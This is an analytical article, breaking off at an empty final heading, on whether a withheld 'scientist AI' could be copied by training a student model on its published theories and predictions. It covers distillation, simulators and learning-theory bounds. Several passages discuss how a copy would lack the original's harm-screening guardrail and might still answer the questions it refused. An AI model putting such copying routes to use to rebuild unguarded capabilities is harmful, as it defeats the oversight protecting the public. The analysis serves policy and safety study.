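# Can published AI-generated theories be used to train a copy of a withheld scientific model?

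## What would be published, what would be withheld, and what counts as a copy

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer who considers a model too dangerous to hand over can keep the weights private and still publish some of what the model produces. Such a model is a withheld model, and its published theories, explanations and predictions are a published corpus. If outsiders can train their own model on the corpus and get something close to the original, withholding the weights has achieved less than it seemed to. How close they could come depends on what the developer publishes and on what counts as close.

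### The scientist AI

The clearest case of a model whose output would be worth publishing in bulk is the scientist AI, a proposed system that would form explanatory theories from data and give probabilities for answers to questions, without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which act in the world to reach goals and which, they argue, may come to deceive people or escape their control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led the work and founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system.

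The design has two parts. The world model generates theories and weighs each one by how well it explains the data and how short it is:

weight of theory T ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

If two theories fit the data equally well but one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets 1/1,024 as much weight. The inference machine, a neural network, then uses the weighted theories to assign a probability to any answer. Ideally, this probability would be the weighted average of every possible theory's prediction. Nobody can compute that average, so the network learns to approximate it.

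Suppose the question is whether a ceramic tile heated to 220 °C will crack when plunged into water at 20 °C. Under one theory, with a weight of 0.8, uneven shrinking causes cracks, and this tile has a 90% chance of cracking. Under a rival theory, with a weight of 0.2, pores left over from firing cause cracks, and the chance is 40%. The combined chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%.

Anyone trying to copy the system would have a fixed target. The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. For a given body of data and a given way of measuring length, each consistent question also has only one correct probability, which the network approaches as its developers use more computing power to train it.

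Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) revised the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A network called the Predictor does the job of the inference machine. It takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. A second component, the Explainer, takes over part of the world model's role by proposing further statements that bear on the question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements and averages over them. The system can return the statements along with the resulting probability, as a record of the explanation.

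The revision also changes the training data. Software would rewrite most ordinary sources as records that somebody made a claim, and would reserve the plain factual form for measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses still to be judged. The Predictor could then learn that people assert X, and would not have to treat X as true. So far this step is only a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the empirical tests to future work.

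No full-scale scientist AI exists. As of 2025, the training methods behind the proposal had worked only on short theories in single fields, with networks much smaller than those of the leading AI systems. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions. LawZero also expects the system to generate hypotheses for researchers in fields such as medicine and climate science (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026), and this is the use that would fill a published corpus.

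### Four things a developer could publish

A scientist AI could add at least four kinds of item to the public record. The table gives an invented example of each for the question about the tile.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Theory | A brittle solid cracks on sudden cooling when the tension in its surface exceeds its strength. The tension grows with the drop in temperature, the stiffness of the material and the amount it shrinks per degree. |
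| Explanation | The surface of this tile would cool by 200 degrees while the core was still hot. The core would keep the surface from shrinking, and the resulting tension would exceed the tile's strength. |
| Bare prediction | The tile will crack. |
| Prediction with its probability | The tile will crack, with probability 0.80. |

The theory covers the most cases, including glass, other ceramics and temperatures nobody asked about, provided the reader can measure the quantities in it and do the calculation. Bengio and colleagues intend to train the inference machine largely on examples that the world model generates, and an outsider who had the theories might try the same. But a theory published alone gives only part of what the world model had. A reader who knows only the theory about shrinking would put the chance of a crack at 90%. To get 80%, the reader also needs the rival theory and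 the weight given to each.

An explanation shows how to apply a theory to one case, in as much detail as the developer chose to publish. In the 2025 design, explanations are summaries, and only people with access to the system can ask it to justify any step in more detail. Many current language models produce a longer text called a reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step working that comes before the final answer. Traces and explanations overlap, but a developer can publish a short explanation and withhold the trace.

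### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. From here on, a copy means a student whose makers want it to approximate a withheld model. Distillation is common and has many harmless uses. Bengio and colleagues, citing Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), suggest it for the scientist AI itself. A powerful general system could be the teacher for narrow ones that "inherit generalization properties" from it but know only one area of science. The developer would have full access to the teacher, but outsiders would not.

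In training, the student gives its own probabilities for the possible answers to a question. A formula scores the gap between those probabilities and the teacher's label, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the score. The usual formula is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ t(y) ln s(y)

Here t(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y, s(y) is the student's, and the sum runs over the possible answers. A hard label gives only an answer, so t is 1 for "cracks" and 0 for "stays whole". A soft label keeps the teacher's probabilities, 0.80 and 0.20.

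With the soft label, the student's loss on one tile is 0.59 if it puts the chance of cracking at 60%, 0.50 at 80%, and 0.93 at 99%. The loss is lowest at 80%, the teacher's own figure. With the hard label, the loss is 0.22 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%, so training pushes the student toward certainty. The student could learn roughly where cracking begins from many hard labels on similar tiles, but not how sure the teacher was about any one tile.

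A scientist AI produces probabilities by design, so its ordinary outputs are soft labels. The developer could remove the probabilities before publishing, but that would discard the honest account of uncertainty that is a main reason for building the system.

It also matters who picks the questions. With query access, the copier can question the teacher directly and choose each question based on the last answer. To find the temperature at which the tile starts to crack, they could ask about the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. With a fixed corpus, the copier has only the outputs that someone else chose to publish. The corpus may grow every month and still contain nothing near the threshold. The usefulness of a fixed corpus therefore depends on its coverage, meaning how closely the published questions resemble those the copy will have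 to answer. A developer who publishes theories and predictions but takes no outside questions offers a fixed corpus, while one who also runs a public question service offers query access, whether or not they release the weights.

### Three levels of replication

"Approximates the withheld model" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

1. The copy agrees with the teacher on questions like those in the corpus. Trained on published predictions about tiles, it gives nearly the same probabilities for other tiles of the same sort.
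2. The copy matches the teacher's accuracy on new questions in the field. It does as well as the teacher on, say, a newly invented glass, with experiments as the judge.
3. The copy matches the teacher's ability to form new theories. Given measurements that no published theory explains, it comes up with a good explanation about as often as the teacher would.

Agreement is the easiest to test, since the copier can set aside part of the corpus and compare. It includes agreement on mistakes, so if the teacher is wrong about one tile in ten, a perfect copy at this level is wrong about the same tiles. Accuracy on new questions is separate, since a student that also learns from real experiments could become more accurate than its teacher while agreeing with it less. Both levels concern what the inference machine does. The world model, or the Explainer in the revised design, forms new theories, and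 this ability is much harder to measure because the test needs fresh data and a way to judge theories that nobody has seen before.

### Why a developer might withhold the weights

The case for withholding the model starts with the dangers that Bengio and colleagues list in their own proposal. A user could exploit the system to design biological weapons, improve explosives or tailor propaganda to influence an election. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result.

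Bengio and colleagues' main technical defense is a guardrail that checks each answer before it is released. In the 2025 version, a second instance of the scientist AI estimates the probability that a question or its answer will lead to harm, and the user gets no answer if that probability is above a set threshold. The 2026 version estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and returns "noprediction" when the increase is too large. They do not think this is enough, and in 2025 they also called for security measures around the system's use, legislation and treaties. The 2026 safety argument addresses hidden goals in the Predictor and does not cover deliberate misuse by people.

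In the revised design, the guardrail is part of a layer of code around the Predictor, so someone who had the weights could run the Predictor without that layer. Open models in general have this problem, which supports the 2025 warning that bad actors might "turn the non-agentic AI into an unguarded agent" for military or economic ends. Keeping the weights closed means every user has to go through the guardrail.

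A copy would lack the original's guardrail, because its makers would train a network on the original's answers, while the code that refuses dangerous questions would stay with the developer. The published corpus should contain few dangerous answers if the guardrail screened it before publication. The threat from a copy therefore depends on how accurately it can generalize from ordinary published chemistry and biology to the questions the original refused. The corpus covers that area worst, so high agreement with the original on published questions would be little evidence of the copy's accuracy there.

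### The evidence available

A direct test would need a working scientist AI, a large public corpus of its output and a serious attempt to copy it. No such AI exists, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. Learning theory gives exact results about how many answers a student model needs to copy a teacher, but only for far simpler predictors. Experimenters have trained many language models on text from other language models, but those teachers learned mainly by imitating human writing rather than by weighing theories. Work with scientific predictors is closer in subject, but the student receives only predictions, without theories. Other experiments use set-ups built to test whether a student can learn things from a teacher's outputs that are not stated in them. Some models with closed weights have public catalogues of predictions, such as AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's predictions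 of which small changes to human proteins cause disease, but these contain scores without explanations. The largest attempts at copying have targeted commercial language models, which the copiers could query with questions of their choice.

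## Why published theories might be enough to rebuild the predictor

Outsiders who have a withheld model's theories may not need its answers to train a copy. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it. The world model needs real observations to find good theories. The inference machine needs many more examples, but its training "can, in principle, rely solely on synthetic data", meaning examples simulated from the theories. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, by Bengio and Hu, had already pointed out that only computing power limits the number of such examples.

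Both works describe how a developer would train its own system, but nothing in the argument depends on who does the training. An outsider could follow the same route:

1. Take a published theory and write it as a simulator, a program that generates made-up cases in which the theory holds.
2. Run the simulator many times and turn each case into questions by hiding some of the facts. The simulator has a record of the hidden facts, so every question comes with its answer.
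3. Train a neural network on these questions and answers until it gives good probabilities for questions it has not seen.

Real-world data is needed only to identify the leading theories, so outsiders don't have to collect it if the developer publishes those theories. Gaps in the published predictions would also matter much less, because the copier can ask the simulator any question. That includes questions the developer's guardrail refused, as long as a published theory applies to them.

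### A page of rules and a large network

The proposal's example is the board game Go, whose world model is nine rules that fit on one page of code. Nobody can compute perfect play from these rules, and playing well takes a large neural network. A network that imitates expert games can learn to play about as well as the experts. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players by playing against itself under the rules, without using any human games.

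Other groups then rebuilt this ability, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares how much computing was needed. DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero, the next version, took about 41 TPU-years (a TPU-year is one of Google's AI chips running for a year). Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years. Wu's own program, KataGo, overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. It started with random moves and learned from 4.2 million games against itself, using no games by people or other programs.

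Part of the saving came from training KataGo's network to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game, as well as who would win. When the network was wrong about one corner, training corrected its prediction for that corner. Any simulator can provide similarly detailed feedback, because it records everything that happens in each simulated case. A published prediction, like a chess engine's score for a position, gives only the final answer.

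Go is an easy case, though. Its rules are complete and exact, and DeepMind had published the training method that Wu improved on. Someone copying a scientist AI might have incomplete theories and know little about how the developer trained the inference machine.

### Wet grass

Scientists often need to infer a cause from its effect. In the proposal's example, it is easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet if it rains, but estimating how likely it is that rain made the grass wet requires considering every other way it could have got wet.

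Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings, a sprinkler independently runs on 10%, and the grass is wet if either happens. A simulator for this theory makes two random draws per morning, one for each cause. On average, 10,000 simulated mornings would come out as follows.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wet | 200 |
| Yes | No | Wet | 1,800 |
| No | Yes | Wet | 800 |
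| No | No | Dry | 7,200 |

The grass is wet on 2,800 mornings, so P(wet) = 0.28. It rained on 2,000 of those, so P(rain given wet) = 0.71, and the sprinkler ran on 1,000, so P(sprinkler given wet) = 0.36. We can also use the same simulation to answer questions that nobody planned for. If someone sees the sprinkler running on a wet morning, the chance of rain is 200 in 1,000, or 0.20, the same as on any other morning.

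Now suppose the developer publishes only the 0.71. In a town where it rains on half of all mornings and the sprinkler runs on 40%, the probability of rain given wet grass is also 0.71, but the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.57. Even a reader who knows that rain and the sprinkler are independent and are the only causes of wet grass can infer only that the probability that the sprinkler ran is between 0.29 and 1.

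As variables are added, the set of answers a theory can give quickly becomes much larger than the theory itself. Take 30 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct causes. The theory lists each variable's causes and gives a probability for each combination of their values. Three causes have eight combinations, so the theory needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 probabilities. A table giving the probability of every combination of all 30 variables would need 2³⁰ entries, about a billion. There are even more possible questions, because each variable may be known to be true, known to be false or unknown, which gives 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, different sets of observations. Learning theory addresses how many published answers a copier would need without the theory.

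### One network for every question

A computer can still add up all the cases for 30 variables, but each further variable can double the work, so large models need a shortcut. The proposal uses amortized inference, which *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines as using earlier solutions, or other advance computation, to solve later inference problems faster. Here the advance computation is training the network. Training takes a lot of computation, but the developer does it only once, and each answer afterward takes little.

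Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, carried out every step that comes after writing the theory. They worked with causal models of the kind that medical software uses to link diseases to symptoms. They generated complete made-up cases from the model and hid a random share of the variables in each one, from almost none to almost all. They then trained a single network with cross-entropy loss to give a probability for every variable. The trained network could take any set of observations and estimate the probability of every other variable.

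Reference answers for testing the networks came from 300 million simulated samples of the causal model. The best network was off by about half a percentage point on average, but its largest error for each set of observations averaged 30 percentage points. A copy could therefore match the original almost perfectly overall and still, in a typical case, be badly wrong about one variable, possibly the patient's disease.

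Douglas and colleagues could reduce such errors because they still had the theory. They used the network to propose likely cases, then used the causal model's probabilities to correct the weight of each proposal. The answers passed a 95% correlation with the reference after 250,000 samples, while sampling without the network reached only 92% after 2 million. A student trained only on published answers has no theory with which to make this correction.

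Scientists also do this with models taken from the literature. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the same workflow for models of human cognition. The researcher picks plausible parameter values at random, simulates an experiment with each set, and trains networks to estimate the parameters from the simulated data. The trained networks can then analyze data from a real experiment almost instantly.

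### Turning words into a simulator

Douglas and colleagues started with a causal model that a computer could already run, but a published theory might be a paragraph of prose. The 2025 proposal allows theories in natural or formal language. In the 2026 revision, Bengio and colleagues treat a causal model as a computer program that supplies an equation for each variable. If the developer published those programs, a copier would not first have to turn prose into a model that a computer can run.

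Prose leaves more room for error. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a paper on how to document social simulations, cites the complaint that two readers of the same documentation routinely build different models. Language models can now do part of the work of turning prose into code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the rules of a game in ordinary language, along with records of play, and had it write a simulator in Python. A standard search program using the simulator played better than the language model did when it chose moves directly.

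The usual test of such a simulator is whether it predicts the next position correctly in random games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that a simulator can pass this test and still be inadequate for playing well. A rule that rarely matters in random play can decide a game between strong players. Someone copying a scientist AI would have a similar problem, since a simulator might match every published prediction about ordinary cases but be wrong about unusual ones.

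The results for scientific papers are mixed. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*) asked AI agents to reproduce 85 claims from 10 papers by rebuilding the calculations behind them. The best system succeeded on 53%. All the other systems had success rates near zero on claims where they had to work out the procedure mainly from the paper's text. Where the agents also had the original researchers' specialized code, trained models or data, the rates were between 37% and 71%. In a separate test that didn't involve running code, a system usually understood the claim but often could not recover the settings the calculation needed. The agents used models from early 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

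Social science looks easier. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents given only a description of the methods and the original data for 48 papers largely recovered the published results. Some failures were the agents' mistakes, and others came from papers that omitted necessary details. Many of these analyses probably follow standard statistical recipes, which a short description can convey.

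### Missing numbers

A clear theory can also lack the numbers needed to run it. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, tried to rebuild 455 published differential-equation models of biological processes, with a specialist spending about a week on each. They could reproduce 51% from the published description and another 12% after correcting errors or getting help from the original authors. They could not reproduce the remaining 37%, even though they required a match with only one main figure from each paper. Of the 99 failures they could explain, 52 lacked parameter values and 44 lacked starting conditions, with some lacking both.

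Software can find the numbers if they are in the text. *Bridging Literature and the Universe Via A Multi-Agent Large Language Model System* (2025) reports a system that extracts simulation settings from cosmology papers. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong settings, is 98%. A developer who wanted to hinder copying would therefore have to leave the numbers out altogether.

Even then, a copier might be able to work out the secret numbers from the published predictions. Suppose the developer states that rain and the sprinkler independently wet the grass and keeps both frequencies secret, but publishes two predictions, P(wet) = 0.28 and P(rain given wet) = 0.71. Multiplying the two gives the chance of rain, 0.20. The grass stays dry on 72% of mornings and it doesn't rain on 80%, so the sprinkler must be off on 0.72 / 0.80, or 90%, of mornings and on for the other 10%. Tiwari and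 colleagues did something similar when they read missing starting values off published graphs. In a large theory, some numbers may barely affect any published prediction, and a copier could not recover those.

### The cost of computing answers

A theory does not include the work of drawing conclusions from it. The equations of quantum physics are short, but nobody can use them to calculate the exact behavior of a large molecule. Chemists use rougher theories that cover less and need far less computation, and biologists use even rougher ones. Someone trying to copy the model with only the fundamental equations would have almost nothing usable for biology.

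The scientist AI would probably publish theories that are easier to use than that. Bengio and colleagues expect it to face the same limits as human scientists. If inference with a theory takes too much computation, the network will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data and give more weight to an approximation that takes less. The leading theories should therefore be ones that the developer's own network can handle, which also makes them easier for outsiders to use.

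The copier still has to pay for training. A copier with a hundredth of the developer's budget would get a rougher approximation from the same theories. The fall from 74 GPU-years to 1.4 in Go suggests that such a lead can shrink quickly once people work on efficiency. A copier who cared about only one field could also train on that field alone. Published predictions would help most with the expensive questions, because each one provides the result of a calculation the developer has already paid for. A copier could train mainly on simulated cases and add the published answers where simulation costs too much.

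### Fields without a short theory

In some fields, scientists have found no theory that predicts well and have had to fit the data with machine learning instead. Bengio and colleagues hope that their system could still break such problems into many small causal mechanisms, some with complicated formulas. As a last resort, its "theory" could be the parameters of a specialized predictor. Publishing that theory would mean publishing the predictor's weights. If the developer withheld it, outsiders would have only the system's answers to learn from.

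At the other extreme, a short theory can be more useful than the network it came from. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) trained a network to simulate the motion of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a short formula that reproduced what the network had learned. The formula made far more accurate predictions than the network. It should also work for whole galaxies, whereas the network was accurate only in situations like those in its training data. In a field like this, withholding the weights would protect almost nothing if the theory were published.

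### Publishing only the leading theory

A copy trained only on the leading theory will get some answers wrong. Suppose that theory has a weight of 0.6 and gives an experiment a 90% chance of success, while a rival with a weight of 0.4 gives it 20%. The withheld model's answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. The copy would answer 90%, and more training would only reinforce that figure.

The gap widens if the experiment fails. Each theory's weight is then multiplied by the probability it assigned to failure, which is 0.1 for the leading theory and 0.8 for the rival. After rescaling, the rival has 84% of the weight. For a second experiment of the same kind, the withheld model would now give a 31% chance of success, while the copy would still give 90%. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn developers that training on simulations from a single overconfident model can lead to "false treasures",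 opportunities that exist only in the model.

Publishing the rival theory but hiding the weights would not help the developer much. Anyone with both theories and the published answer of 62% can work out that the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With many rivals, the copier would need more published answers. If the developer never published the rivals, the copier would have to think of them independently.

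### Finding new theories

The third level of replication requires coming up with theories. A copy built by the steps above could agree with the withheld model on familiar questions and, where the theories are right, match its accuracy on new ones, but it would have no way to replace a theory that failed.

Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The altimeter gives the height of any spot the person visits, just as a scientist can score any proposed theory, but it does not show where the next mountain is. Published theories give outsiders the locations of the mountains that the withheld model has already found, which may offer some hints about where to look next.

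A copier could try to train a network for this task too. In *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022) trained a network entirely on simulated data to predict from a set of measurements which variables cause which. It clearly outperformed existing methods on simulated data and on partly simulated data about gene activity, and it worked on much larger problems than those in its training. *Do-PFN* (2025) applies a similar idea to predicting the effects of interventions, using training data from many simulated causal models. A corpus of published theories could make such training more realistic by showing what causal structures in a field tend to look like. However, Lorch and colleagues' network only connects variables that somebody has already chosen to measure, whereas many important theories introduced something new, such as the gene or the electron.

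The search also needs fresh data. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that observations alone cannot identify the correct causal theory. If two things occur together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or a third may cause both, and only an experiment or a prior assumption can settle which. The post criticizes the scientist AI on these grounds, since it does not act in the world. Bengio and colleagues answer that the system can help design experiments for people to carry out. The developer would then have the results, but a copier would have them only if the developer published them or somebody else repeated the work.

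A copier who could not find new theories could wait for the developer to publish them, then write a simulator for each one and train the copy on it. The copy would lag behind the original by however long those steps take.

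## What learning theory says about copying a predictor from its answers

If a developer publishes answers but keeps the theories private, anyone copying the model has to find a predictor that matches the model's answers to other questions. Learning theory, the mathematics of how much data a learner needs, has exact results for simple versions of this problem.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose the copier has a finite list H of candidate predictors, one of which always agrees with the teacher. Suppose also that the published questions are a random sample of the ones the copy will face later. The copier tests every candidate on the published questions and keeps any that matches the teacher's answers on all of them.

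A bad candidate might pass by luck. If it disagrees with the teacher on more than a share ε of all questions, its chance of passing m random ones is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one of |H| candidates passes by luck is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the copier will accept, gives

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

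With m examples, any candidate that passes agrees with the teacher on at least a fraction 1 − ε of questions, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses the same bound, up to a constant factor, for models that learn to act by imitating an expert.

Exactly 1,000 bits can describe at most 2^1,000 predictors, so ln|H| is about 693. For 99% agreement with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and the copier needs (693 + 3)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. If the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the copier needs about 69 million. Cutting the risk of failure from one in twenty to one in a million adds only about 1,100 examples in either case.

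The number of bits in a real model is hard to measure, because its weight file can be much longer than the description the model needs. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to describe language models in fewer bits. A student model generates candidate training examples, and a teacher model selects the ones the student learns from. A record of these selections is enough to rebuild the student, and each selection takes few bits when the two models already nearly agree. For models trained with the most efficient balance of model size and data, the record took about one bit per parameter.

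At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would need about 69 billion labelled examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real training often needs far fewer. A language model of that size, trained at the same balance, learns from about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The copier can also shorten the description. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same performance. The copier may also use any system of description fixed before seeing the corpus, such as listing how each candidate differs from an existing open model. If listing the differences takes a hundredth as many bits as the full description, the bound falls about a hundredfold. A copier who starts with a good model of chemistry may therefore need far fewer answers than one who starts from nothing.

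### Errors, imperfect matches and computing

The 70,000 figure assumes that one candidate matches the teacher perfectly and that the published answers are exactly the teacher's. If the developer's staff mistyped a few answers, the copier's test would reject the right candidate. The copier then has to accept candidates with some mistakes, and it becomes harder to tell a good candidate from a lucky one. Qiu and colleagues use a bound for this situation, in which the gap between a candidate's error on the corpus and its error on new questions is at most

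√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where L is the length of the candidate's description in bits and n is the number of examples. For 1,000 bits and a gap of 0.01, n is about 3.5 million, 50 times the earlier figure.

The bound also doesn't account for computing time. Nobody can test 2^1,000 candidates one by one, and for some predictors there may be no faster method. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) discusses rules that depend on only a few of many yes-or-no inputs. Suppose that whether a material is superconducting depends on 10 of 1,000 such features, in a way nobody knows. By the first bound, about 77,000 correctly labeled examples are enough to find the rule. But computer scientists conjecture that if some labels are wrong, finding it from random examples takes on the order of 1,000^10, or 10^30, operations.

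Query access makes this problem easy. The copier can change one group of features at a time and see whether the answer changes, which takes a few thousand questions. A public question service could therefore reveal a rule that is impractical to learn from the same developer's fixed corpus, even if the corpus contains enough information to determine the rule.

### When the corpus is not a random sample

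A real developer would choose what to publish. It would probably leave out dangerous answers, and it might prefer surprising ones.

Suppose 5% of the questions in a field are dangerous and the guardrail removes all of them. A copy that agreed with the teacher on 99% of the remaining questions and on none of the dangerous ones would have an overall agreement of 94%. Publishing ten times as many safe answers could bring that close to 95% without improving agreement on the dangerous questions. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) studies the extreme case, where nothing links one question to another. In that case, the best fit to the data leaves the student's answer to any unseen question arbitrary.

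Real questions are related. The same laws of chemistry apply to fertilizers and explosives, so a copy that has learned those laws could get many of the missing answers right.

Rare topics cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of the corpus but 10% of the questions the copy is later asked. A copy could match 99.9% of the corpus but get the whole topic wrong, and so fail on 10% of those questions. Because the topic is 100 times more common in use, the copier needs an error rate of 0.01% on the corpus, instead of 1%, to guarantee 99% agreement later. For the 1,000-bit predictor, that takes about 7 million examples instead of 70,000.

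Publishing answers because they are surprising can be even more misleading. Suppose the teacher agrees with a textbook rule on 950 of 1,000 questions, and the developer publishes only the 50 exceptions. A student that always contradicts the textbook would match every published answer but agree with the teacher on only 5% of the 1,000 questions.

A copier who knew how the developer chose which answers to publish could undo this. If the developer announced that it had checked all 1,000 questions and published every exception, the copier could infer that the other 950 answers match the textbook's. Removing answers for safety hides more, because knowing that a question was too dangerous to answer doesn't reveal the answer.

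A well-chosen corpus can also make copying much easier. Machine teaching is the study of how someone who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) uses a predictor with a single threshold, like the temperature at which a tile starts to crack. Locating the threshold to within a thousandth of the range takes about 1,000 random examples. A learner that can choose its questions, halving the range with each one, needs about 10.

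A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples to teach it. In *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021), the teacher puts one example just below the threshold and the other the same distance above it, so the student can find the threshold by taking the midpoint. This works only if the student is looking for a threshold and the teacher knows how the student learns.

A developer who wants to explain its results clearly would naturally choose borderline cases, because they show readers where a rule changes. These cases are also the most useful for training a copy, so a short, well-edited corpus could reveal more about the model than a much longer list of routine predictions.

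### Distillation by someone who has the teacher

Boix-Adserà gives a formal theory of distillation with much smaller numbers. The aim is to turn a teacher into a student of some chosen type, such as a small decision tree, that agrees with it on at least a share 1 − ε of questions. If the chosen type is rich enough to match every possible teacher as closely as anyone likes, the number of random questions needed is only

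n = ln(1/δ) / ε

For 99% agreement with 95% confidence, that is 300 questions. The number is the same whether the teacher takes 1,000 bits to describe or a billion.

The algorithm needs so few questions because it receives the teacher itself as an input. If the teacher is a neural network, the algorithm gets its weights and can compute its answer to any question. It uses the 300 questions only to learn which questions tend to come up, so that the student can be accurate on those.

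Distillation can be impossible even with access to the teacher's weights. In Boix-Adserà's simplest example, the teacher always outputs 0 and the only available student always outputs 1, so more data can't help.

In other cases every available student is imperfect, and the aim is to find the best one. Boix-Adserà constructs an example where coming within one percentage point of the best student takes at least a quarter as many samples as there are possible inputs. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are about a billion inputs, so the distiller would need at least about 270 million samples. With infinitely many possible inputs, no finite number of samples is enough in some cases.

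Boix-Adserà suggests that a large company could train a model at great expense and smaller organizations could then distill it cheaply. This works if the company releases the weights. Someone with only published answers faces the older, harder problem of learning from examples and needs the 70,000 or 69 million examples given by the earlier bound. In this idealized setting, the difference between 300 and 69 million is a rough measure of how much protection withholding the weights provides.

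Inspecting the weights can also reduce the computing needed to copy a model. Boix-Adserà gives a fast method for extracting a decision tree from a network that has learned one. The method reads the network's internal activity and requires that simple sums of this activity reveal the tree's intermediate steps. When someone can only ask the network questions, the general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method to exist. Withholding the weights therefore rules out some methods of copying, even if the developer answers unlimited questions.

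### How much one label can tell the copier

One hard label doesn't show the teacher's confidence, but a copier can estimate it by counting many random ones. Suppose the teacher gives a tile an 80% chance of cracking, and the developer publishes labels drawn at random with that probability. The share of draws labeled "cracks" then estimates the probability, with a typical error after n draws of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). Reducing that error to one percentage point takes 1,600 draws, whereas one soft label gives the probability directly.

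A yes-or-no answer (a hard label) can carry at most 1 bit. A probability rounded to the nearest percent (a soft label) has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. A copier would need at least 1,000,000 hard labels, but possibly as few as 150,000 soft ones, to single out one predictor from all those that take 1,000,000 bits to describe. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest 10% would reduce the maximum for a soft label to 3.5 bits.

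Zhao and Zhu worked out how quickly a student's error can fall in the worst case when questions have several possible answers. They measure error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and teacher's probabilities, averaged over questions. The student sees random questions from a fixed set and has to learn each one separately. The table gives the number of items needed for an error of 0.01 with 1,000 questions and 10 possible answers each. It leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios between its numbers are meaningful.

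| Published for each item | Error after n items, with S questions and A answers | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities | √(SA/n) | 100 million |
| One such answer and its probability | SA/n | 1 million |
| The probabilities of all the answers | S/n | 100,000 |

If the teacher is nearly certain about everything, answers without probabilities are much more useful for training a copy than the first row suggests. Removing the probabilities would therefore hinder copying most in the areas where the teacher is unsure.

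In the middle row, where the student sees one answer and its probability, the obvious method of weighting the usual cross-entropy loss by that probability produces an inaccurate copy. Zhao and Zhu show that the student learns the teacher's probabilities squared and rescaled. Where the teacher gives 80% and 20%, the student ends up with 94% and 6%, and more data doesn't correct the error. Zhao and Zhu fix it with a different loss.

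When questions are linked by a simple rule, a few soft labels can be enough to recover everything. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, study a teacher that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. With two inputs, the rule is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the developer publishes a probability of 0.731 for inputs (1, 0) and 0.953 for inputs (1, 1). The log-odds, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, are 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2. The copier can now reproduce all the teacher's predictions, apart from small rounding errors. In general, copying a teacher with d inputs takes d soft labels. Hard labels would only show whether each probability is above or below 50%.

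What the copy learns still depends on which inputs the published cases cover. If every case had 0 for the second input, a student starting from zero weights would leave w₂ at 0, and the copy would treat that input as irrelevant. Phuong and Lampert prove that with fewer than d examples, the student learns only the part of the teacher that lies in the directions the data cover. A neural network is far more complicated than this teacher, so we shouldn't expect to recover one from only as many soft labels as it has inputs.

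### Answers that were expensive to compute

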